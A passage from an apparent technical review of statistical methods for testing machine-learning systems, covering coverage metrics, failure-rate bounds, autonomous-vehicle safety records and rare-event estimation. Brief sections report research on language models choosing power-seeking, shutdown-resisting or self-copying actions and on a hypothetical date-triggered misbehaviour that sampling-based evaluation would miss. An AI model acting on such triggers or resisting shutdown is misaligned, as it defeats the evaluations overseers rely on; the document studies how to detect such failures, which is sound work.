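Raising coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. This may be partly because the added term competes with the algorithm's original goal of fooling the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of another critical study, also found that tests designed to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than tests that followed the network's gradients.

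Earlier evidence for neuron coverage came largely from experiments in which adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. Some coverage measures divide the range of each neuron's output into many small sections and count how many the tests reach. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial examples throughout this finely divided space, while natural samples were sparse. It argues that the earlier experiments exposed faults because researchers were searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had little to do with it.

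Ren and colleagues separated the two explanations with a control group. They altered 5,000 texts that a language model had classified correctly. Some alterations, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne", made the model give a wrong answer, while others, such as changing "How" to "Htow", left its answer the same. If errors raise coverage, the first group should raise it much more than the second. One coverage measure counts neurons whose output falls outside its usual range. In LLaMA-type models, it rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and by 21.6 with the harmless ones. The average difference across all measures and models was about 0.3 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do raise coverage, but any new text raises it almost as much.

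The measures did better as indicators of variety. Of 33 combinations of measure and model, 26 correctly reflected how varied the texts were and 30 reflected how many categories they came from. Using coverage to guide how new tests were created produced only 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. The models in the study are old and small by the standards of 2026, and computing these measures takes more compute as models grow.

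Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined NLC, a prominent attempt to measure coverage without arbitrary thresholds. NLC measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the output. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set appears to cover less. NLC's designers chose to ignore any test that lowers the figure, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the final figure is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the highest and lowest results for one network differed by 10.42%.

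Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell when to stop. Measures that count cells have all three properties automatically. They leave open whether a continuous measure can have all three without someone choosing cells or thresholds, though they suggest that a measure of volume might have the first two.

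### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how unfamiliar each test is to the network. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for a test input and compare this list of numbers with the lists from the training data. One version of their score estimates the density of the training lists and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the new one. Another version, for classifiers, is a ratio of two distances:

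surprise = a / b.

Here a is the distance from the new list to the nearest training list that the network puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that training list to the nearest one in a different class. If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A high value means the input is far from familiar examples of its class, relative to the gap between classes.

To measure *surprise coverage*, testers divide the range of surprise values from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal intervals and calculate the share that contain at least one test. They have to choose a limit because inputs can be arbitrarily surprising. If seven of ten intervals contain a test, coverage is 70%. Doubling the limit while keeping the intervals the same width halves coverage to 35%, unless some tests fall in the new intervals.

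The argument for the method is that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause errors and so make better tests. In experiments by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, surprise scores separated adversarial images from ordinary ones perfectly in the best case on handwritten digits and almost as well on small photographs. Retraining networks on examples with a wide range of surprise improved their accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5%. This shows that the scores can help engineers choose useful examples, but it doesn't show that a test set has covered what matters.

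Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, identify two reasons for caution. Within the same network, the choice of layer (the group of neurons to record) can lower the score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.99 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. Retraining the network from a different random starting point can also change the results substantially. An auditor could therefore get different coverage figures for two equally accurate copies of a detector.

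Variation inside cells is also a problem for surprise coverage, and an extreme one. Each interval contains all inputs that are about equally surprising, whatever the reason. A horse on the motorway and a lens covered in mud could fall in the same interval, and a test of one would count as covering both.

### Kinds of input not yet seen

A log of real use allows a statistical question: how likely is the next input to be of a kind that the log does not contain? Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. The standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

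missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If a delivery company has logged 10,000 scenes and 120 kinds of scene occur once, the estimate is 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

We can see why this works by removing one scene from the log and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. If it does not, that scene would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the kind occurs once in the full log, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 scenes. So 1.2% of the scenes would have been new, and the next scene should have about the same chance of being new. The calculation uses no information about unseen kinds, including how many there are.

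*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true distribution. For 10,000 observations, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.8 percentage points. The error in the example is probably smaller. If another 60 kinds occur twice, it is about 0.15 percentage points by a standard approximation.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from the distribution of interest, but video frames are not independent. If the company logged 30 nearly identical frames of every scene, no kind would occur exactly once, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. The company should instead count separate scenes, preferably from separate journeys. *NOVA* (2026), which uses the estimate for AI systems that search for new discoveries, notes that the estimate applies to the process that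 currently generates the samples. The company can therefore use a log from Phoenix to estimate how much of Phoenix is still unseen, but not how much of Tromsø is.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct image is its own kind, nearly all 10,000 occur once and the estimate is close to 100%, which is correct but doesn't help an auditor. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", the estimate is zero. For logged prompts to a language model, the estimate likewise depends on whether the auditor counts exact texts or broad topics.

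*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how coverage depends on how finely inputs are divided into kinds. It uses 1,533 short windows of data from motion sensors worn by two people during activities such as walking. Classifying the windows by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's angle gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, more of the data belonged to kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to kinds that occurred fewer than five times.

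Pal and colleagues use a minimum of five because a kind that has occurred once may still be too rare for a system to have learned it. This is a sensible extension of the missing mass, but the 95% should be treated with caution because they calculated it from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to kinds that never occurred, and because neighbouring windows shared half their data. The 95% mainly shows how sharply the result depends on how the inputs are divided into kinds. An auditor should therefore fix the list of kinds before counting, and also report the estimate for a coarser and a finer list.

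### From coverage to a bound on failure

Coverage is most useful for finding conditions that nobody has tested. If a report lists "dusk, wet road, pallet" as an empty cell, engineers know which test to run next. A missing mass of 1.2% means that about one scene in 80 will be of a new kind, which helps them decide whether to collect more data before deployment. Neither measure shows whether the system fails in those conditions. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out, a single test has low coverage even if it exposes a fault, and a large set of ordinary tests can have high coverage without exposing any.

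The auditor can't derive a limit on failures from coverage without a further assumption, such as that the detector behaves the same way on all scenes of a given kind. Under that assumption, if she tests one scene of every kind in the log and the detector passes each time, it can fail only on kinds that are not in the log. Its failure probability is then at most about 1.2%, give or take the error of the estimate. This limit is 12,000 times too high for a system that should fail less than once in a million inputs, but the true failure probability could be far lower because the detector may handle most new kinds correctly.

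Without uniformity, even the 1.2% limit no longer holds. If one common kind of scene, such as a parked car on a dry road, made up 30% of use and the detector failed on 20% of those scenes, its overall failure probability would be at least 6%, yet a single test of that kind would pass 80% of the time. The auditor can check for this by running more tests within the common kinds. Twenty random scenes of parked cars on dry roads would reveal at least one failure about 99% of the time. But if the detector failed on only one such scene in 10,000, all twenty tests would almost certainly pass.

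## What a run of tests without failure supports

The more tests a system completes without a failure, the lower its failure probability is likely to be. Testers can calculate an upper limit on that probability without knowing the location or shape of the failure region, so the same calculation works for images and text.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has failure probability p and testers draw n inputs independently from D. The system passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be surprising. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that gives a clean run a probability below 5%. The largest value they do not reject is the solution of

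(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000. A language model with that failure probability would fail about 300,000 times a day on a billion daily inputs. The true probability could be far lower, but the tests provide little evidence either way. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ passes all 10,000 tests about 99% of the time, and one with a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ passes them all 99.99% of the time. By the law of likelihood, a clean run hardly favours the second over the first, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

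To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶, testers need three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million tests in total.

The 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that this particular system's failure probability is below the bound. Whatever a system's failure probability, there is at most a 5% chance that it will pass all the tests and receive a bound that is too low. But if a factory made only detectors whose failure probability was above the bound, the bound would be wrong for every detector that passed.

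### What the bound assumes

The rule applies to independent tests. If testers use 10,000 frames from 100 journeys, and the 100 frames from each journey are nearly identical, the run is closer to 100 tests, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%. A camera records three million frames in 28 hours, so even a run that large may contain far fewer independent tests.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the testers sampled from, so a run without failure in Phoenix does not bound the failure probability in Tromsø.

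The system must stay the same throughout the run. If engineers find a failure, fix it and test again, they have to restart the count with new inputs, because the repaired system may fail in new places. They also can't test many versions and report only the one that passed. If each of 20 versions has a failure probability of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of a clean run, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes every test.

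Finally, the bound holds only if the judge recognises every failure. If the judge notices only half of them, at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the judge never notices a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle security flaw in a program, then no number of clean tests limits how often that kind occurs. This is a practical problem for language models, because testers often use another model to grade thousands of answers.

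### Bayesian estimates

An auditor may want to know the probability that the system will handle its next m inputs without failing. To calculate it, she needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible she considered each value of p before the tests.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of n clean tests is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m clean results is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

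P(next m clean, given n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 inputs also produce no failures is 10,001/20,001, or about one half. The chance that the next billion produce no failures is about 1 in 100,000.

A uniform prior assigns a probability of 99.99% to failure rates above 1 in 10,000, which is an odd starting point for a system that engineers have spent years improving. The auditor could instead give each power of ten the same probability, so that p is as likely to lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. This is a log-uniform prior, and it requires her to choose a lowest possible value for p. The table compares three priors after 10,000 clean tests.

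| Prior | Chance that p is below 10⁻⁶, before tests | Same chance, after tests | Chance that the next 10,000 are clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 33% | 63% | 94% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² to 1 | 50% | 77% | 96% |

Depending on her prior, the same tests leave the auditor either almost sure that p is above one in a million or fairly confident that it is below. The last two priors differ only in whether they allow values below one in a billion. Allowing them raises her confidence that p is below one in a million from 63% to 77%, even though 10,000 tests are too few to show whether p is that small.

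She could go further and give even odds that the system is perfect, with a uniform prior over failure rates if it is not. After 10,000 tests without failure, she would be 99.99% sure that it never fails. But Webb and colleagues argue that a network like the obstacle detector almost certainly fails on some inputs, which makes that prior hard to defend.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers in software reliability, including Peter Bishop and Bev Littlewood, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to limit the prior's influence on the result. The auditor states only the part of her prior that she can justify, then calculates the result under the least favourable prior consistent with it.

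For example, evidence about how engineers built a system might make her 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵, and she might want to claim that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Let θ be her prior confidence, ε the value it refers to, and b the larger value she wants to claim. In the least favourable case, the good systems all have p = ε, so they pass the tests as rarely as good systems can. The others have p just above b, so they pass as often as bad systems can. After n clean tests, her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

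θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With 10,000 clean tests, her confidence comes to about 96%. Under the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability requires 30,000 clean tests, so her evidence about the engineering lets her run far fewer. But if that evidence justifies only 50% prior confidence, the same 10,000 tests raise her confidence to just 71%.

The method also shows a limit that an ordinary prior can hide. Suppose she wants more confidence that the failure probability is no higher than the original 10⁻⁵. In the least favourable case, the bad systems have failure probabilities only slightly above 10⁻⁵, so they pass the tests almost as often as the good ones. Her guaranteed confidence then stays at 90% no matter how many tests the system passes. To raise it, she has to justify an assumption about how likely failure probabilities just above 10⁻⁵ are.

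### Very high reliability

Civil aviation uses a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the most critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure. Running continuously, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies about 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid so much testing. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered two approaches. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate a program's failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models still need far too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program.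 If two versions each failed on one input in 10,000, and did so independently, both would fail on the same input only once in 100 million. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that they don't would take about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to show that if an assessor has little prior knowledge and has seen a system run for some period without failing, the odds that it will survive another period of the same length are only about even. They accepted that testers can combine test results with evidence about a program's structure and how it was written, but found that the combined evidence still falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

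The papers conclude that nobody can establish the figure by testing before use, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve a system based on it. They do not show that such systems are unreliable.

Road vehicles have a less demanding target if the standard is an average human driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they meet it. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Some other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to drive these distances, and that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

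Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer drives. This works if an automated vehicle's crashes are about as severe as a human driver's. Counting crashes would make a vehicle that seldom crashed, but always at full speed, look much safer than it was.

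### The record of a driverless fleet

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its vehicles had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. However, their calculation requires that distance to be driven without any deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, including one in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car, and died in hospital.

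The human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so this one counts. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, and would have one or none about a fifth of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

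The evidence on less severe outcomes is much stronger. The table shows crashes per million miles from Waymo's own analysis, which compares its vehicles with human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

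The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends up to about nine, which is still less than a sixth of the human figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently checked an earlier period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. They decided that this was true of only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered across all companies. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

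The assumptions behind the rule of three also affect how far these results apply. Waymo combines miles from many software and hardware releases, so the miles don't test one unchanged system. Waymo argues that researchers often combine data this way for other safety technologies, and that splitting the data by release would leave too few miles for each. The cities where it operates get little snow, and the human rates it uses for comparison exclude freeways.

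The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway where it was not qualified to drive, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Another car swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Understanding AI still found the overall record strong, because other drivers' mistakes had caused most of the 78 crashes. The Waymos' own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

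A system with a low average failure rate can still fail often under one uncommon condition. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, documented Waymos driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. *NHTSA opened a recall query* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of a software fix. Waymo's recall filing on these failures reported no collisions, so they do not appear in crash statistics. In June 2026 the company also recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). An auditor who wants to know how the vehicles behave around school buses needs tests with school buses, and the number of those tests determines the bound she can put on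 the failure rate.

### Forecasting from near misses

A clean run provides little information partly because each test has only two possible results, pass or fail. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A model might refuse two dangerous requests even though its chance of answering is 10⁻⁴ for one and 10⁻⁴⁰ for the other. A pass-or-fail test would give both the same result.

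If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a tester can calculate its probability in one pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If many different answers would count as the behaviour, the tester has to sample repeatedly and record how often it occurs.

Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability q into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q).

The score rises with the probability. It is about −4.5 for 10⁻⁴⁰, −2.2 for 10⁻⁴ and 0.4 for one half. The next step uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, for many distributions, the largest value in a growing sample approaches one of three standard forms after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume the form called the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this assumption implies that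 for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score at which S(ψ) equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% halves the exponent, from 8 to 4. If this trend continues, each tenfold increase in queries halves it again, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a failure. But if users send 100,000 such queries, the forecast chance of at least one harmful answer is roughly one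 in three.

Testers could use the obstacle detector's safety margin in a similar way. A frame that the detector classifies correctly by a narrow margin is a near miss, and the pattern of the narrowest margins may indicate how often the margin falls below zero.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological topics. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each topic, then used small samples of these to forecast results on larger ones. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models.

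They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. In these actions, the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, among other things. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

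| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous queries above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one specified dangerous answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is too large for a precise estimate but small compared with the range of the true values, which spanned dozens of powers of ten. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The tail fit underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts and the bell curve in 72%. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can give a developer false confidence. A bell curve fitted to all the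 scores mostly reflects ordinary queries, and a small error in its shape becomes a large error far out in the tail.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a relevant keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

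Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice on an individual question were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged over groups of questions.

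The forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 90,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, since a billion queries is only slightly further along on a logarithmic scale. They could not check this because measuring the true result would cost too much. The models they used also date from 2024.

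### When a tail fit breaks

The forecast depends on the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries in the test set can change it substantially. The test set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues found that errors generally shrank with more test queries, which fits this explanation. If the scores follow one of the other two standard forms, the line is wrong regardless of the number of queries. A developer can check for these problems by using the first 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of the next 10,000, then running those 10,000.

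That check is unlikely to detect a separate cluster of failures. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a query shows signs that the year is 2032 or later, as in Hilton's example, and one query in 100,000 shows them. The model would fail about 10,000 times in a billion queries, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such query. In that case, the sample's ten highest scores would be the same whether or not the model had this behaviour, so no method that relies on those scores could detect it.

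Extrapolation by tail fitting works when failures are extreme versions of behaviour that already appears in the tests. A model that becomes slightly more willing to answer as a request becomes more persuasive will produce near misses before it fails, but a model that responds to one specific trigger may produce none. Tail fitting is therefore better suited to forecasting gradual weaknesses, such as imperfect refusals, than to finding a sudden switch to different behaviour.

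The rule of three also applies to separate clusters, because it does not depend on near misses. If 1,000 independently drawn queries produce no failures, a cluster in which the model always fails probably makes up less than 0.3% of use. To find a smaller cluster, the auditor needs more tests or a method other than random sampling.

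## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample directly

A run of tests without failure gives an upper limit on the failure probability p, but testers sometimes need an estimate of p itself. The simplest method is direct sampling. Testers draw n inputs from D and divide the number of failures by n. On average they see np failures, and when p is small the count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error e of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np), which gives

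n ≈ 1/(p e²).

To estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of 10%, testers need to observe about 100 failures, however rare failures are. If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes about 100 million independent tests. If p is 10⁻⁹, it takes about 100 billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives this last figure for language models. That is too many tests to run on most systems, particularly if someone has to check every output.

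Researchers have developed several methods that need far fewer tests than direct sampling. Most of them make failures more common in the tests, then correct the estimate to account for this. This works well if the tests reach all the regions where the system fails, but if they miss some, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers sample from a distribution, called the proposal, whose density t they choose to make failures common. They then apply the earlier reweighting formula, which gives each failed test x the weight f(x)/t(x).

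For example, suppose a system receives a single number x from a standard normal distribution and fails whenever x is above 5. Its failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so direct sampling would take about 350 million tests for a 10% error. A tester who knows roughly where the failures are can instead sample from a normal distribution centred on 5 with the same spread. Half of her samples then fail, and the weight of a sample is

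w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

A failure at 5 has a weight of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A failure at 6 has a smaller weight, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, because the proposal increases the frequency of failures there by a larger factor. The average weight, with passes counted as zero, is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. About 570 samples are enough for a 10% error.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows what makes a proposal good. If a share r of the proposal's samples fail, the squared relative error after n samples is

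e² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large if the proposal produces few failures. The second depends on χ², which measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures and is zero if it makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example, the first term is 1 and the second is about 4.7, so most of the error comes from uneven amplification. The ideal proposal would be the original distribution restricted to failures. Every sample would then have weight p, so one sample would be enough, but calculating this proposal's density requires already knowing p.

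Importance sampling also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, which is why Webb and colleagues rejected it for images. The weight is a product over all the dimensions, so small mismatches multiply. For example, if the original distribution is a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and the proposal's standard deviation is 10% too large in each, about four million samples from the proposal are roughly as informative as one from the original distribution.

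### The missed region

Suppose the system also fails whenever x is below −5. The failure probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the tester doesn't know about the second region and keeps the same proposal, her estimate converges to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The probability that a sample from her proposal falls below −5 is about 10⁻²³, so she will almost certainly never draw one.

Her results would look normal. Half of her samples still fail, repeated runs agree with each other, and her calculated error with 1,000 samples is still about 7.5%. The estimate is technically unbiased, because a sample below −5 would have a weight of at least 10¹⁶, which would offset the underestimates from all the runs without one. One such sample among 1,000 would raise the estimated probability to over ten trillion.

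The effective sample size, a common diagnostic for importance sampling, falls when a few samples carry most of the weight. It does not detect the missed region either. In this example, the effective sample size of the sampled failures is about 30% of their number whether or not the second region exists. Yang and colleagues warn that it can remain high while the proposal misses failures that matter, because it uses only the weights of the drawn samples.

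The mixture that DNV recommends limits the weights but is still very likely to miss the second region. If 100 of the 1,000 samples come from the original distribution, the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 1 in 35,000. The tester has to suspect that the second region exists and add a proposal centred on −5 to cover it.

Nobody would miss this region in practice, because a system with one input is easy to search completely. The same error would be much harder to avoid with a detector that has 150,528 inputs, which could have failure regions in thousands of places.

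### Multilevel splitting

Testers can use *multilevel splitting* without knowing in advance where the failures are, but they need a score s(x) that measures how close each input comes to failing and reaches zero at failure. For the obstacle detector, the score on frames that contain an obstacle could be the network's output for "clear" minus its output for "obstacle".

The method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. An input that fails must first be in the top 10% of scores, then in the top 10% of those, and so on. Testers estimate each of these conditional probabilities and multiply them. The procedure is as follows:

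1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and score them.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 100 inputs reach. The estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 inputs and copy the top 100 until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the moved copies. When the threshold reaches zero, calculate the share of inputs that fail and multiply all the estimated probabilities.

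The moves in step 4 turn 1,000 inputs with many duplicates into 1,000 different ones. They follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that, after enough moves, the copies are distributed like D restricted to inputs above the threshold. If a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the rule accepts every permitted move to a higher density and accepts a permitted move to half the density with probability one half.

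If the system fails when a standard normal number exceeds 4.75, p is about 10⁻⁶, and the thresholds fall near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each level has a conditional probability of 0.1, so the product of the six is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 independent inputs at each level, the squared relative error of one level is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The squared errors of the six levels add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is √0.054, or about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million tests to reach the same error.

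The 23% is a best case, because copies of the same input remain similar unless they move a long way. The moves also take much more computation than the initial samples, since each step requires another run of the network. With 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 steps per copy, six levels take roughly 50 million runs. Direct sampling would need about 190 million for the same precision at p = 10⁻⁶, so the saving is modest. The saving increases as p shrinks, because the number of runs grows with the number of levels for splitting but with 1/p for direct sampling. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 110 million runs and direct sampling about 90 trillion.

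Splitting can miss failure regions too. Suppose the detector also fails whenever a particular roadside sign is in view, which happens in one frame in 100,000, and that nothing in frames without the sign indicates this failure. The true failure probability is then about 11 times the estimate of 10⁻⁶. There is a 99% chance that none of the first 1,000 frames includes the sign. If the copies at each level were fresh draws from all frames above the threshold, about 1% of them would show the sign by the time the threshold reached the top 0.1% of frames. But the copies change in small steps, and a partly formed sign doesn't raise the score, so there may be no series of steps that produces the sign while staying above the threshold.

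### Splitting on image networks

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting to neural networks and compared it with direct sampling. They added a stopping rule because the method would otherwise run forever on a system that never fails. If the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the method stops and returns zero.

The smallest network tested receives six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and formal verification had shown that exactly 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with ten billion inputs found no violation for eight of the 172. Where violations were common enough for direct sampling to be accurate, the two methods agreed closely.

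Webb and colleagues then tested image classifiers. They drew random changes to an image, up to a maximum size, and estimated how often the classifier's answer changed. The table gives the settings. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network | Inputs per level | Direct samples | Time for splitting | Time for direct sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car collisions | 10,000 | 10 billion | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
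| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5 billion | A few minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 300 | 5 million | 5 to 15 minutes | 1 hour |

The estimates again matched direct sampling wherever direct sampling was practical, and 30 repeated runs gave nearly identical results. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits, and the method needed more steps per copy to reach similar accuracy on them. The CIFAR-100 network had about two million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

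In a further experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier while they trained it to resist small changes to its inputs. Its failure probability under larger changes fell at first but started to rise after about 20 rounds of training. A pass-or-fail result would not have revealed this reversal. They set the minimum probability for this experiment at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to check by direct sampling.

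### Random prompts to language models

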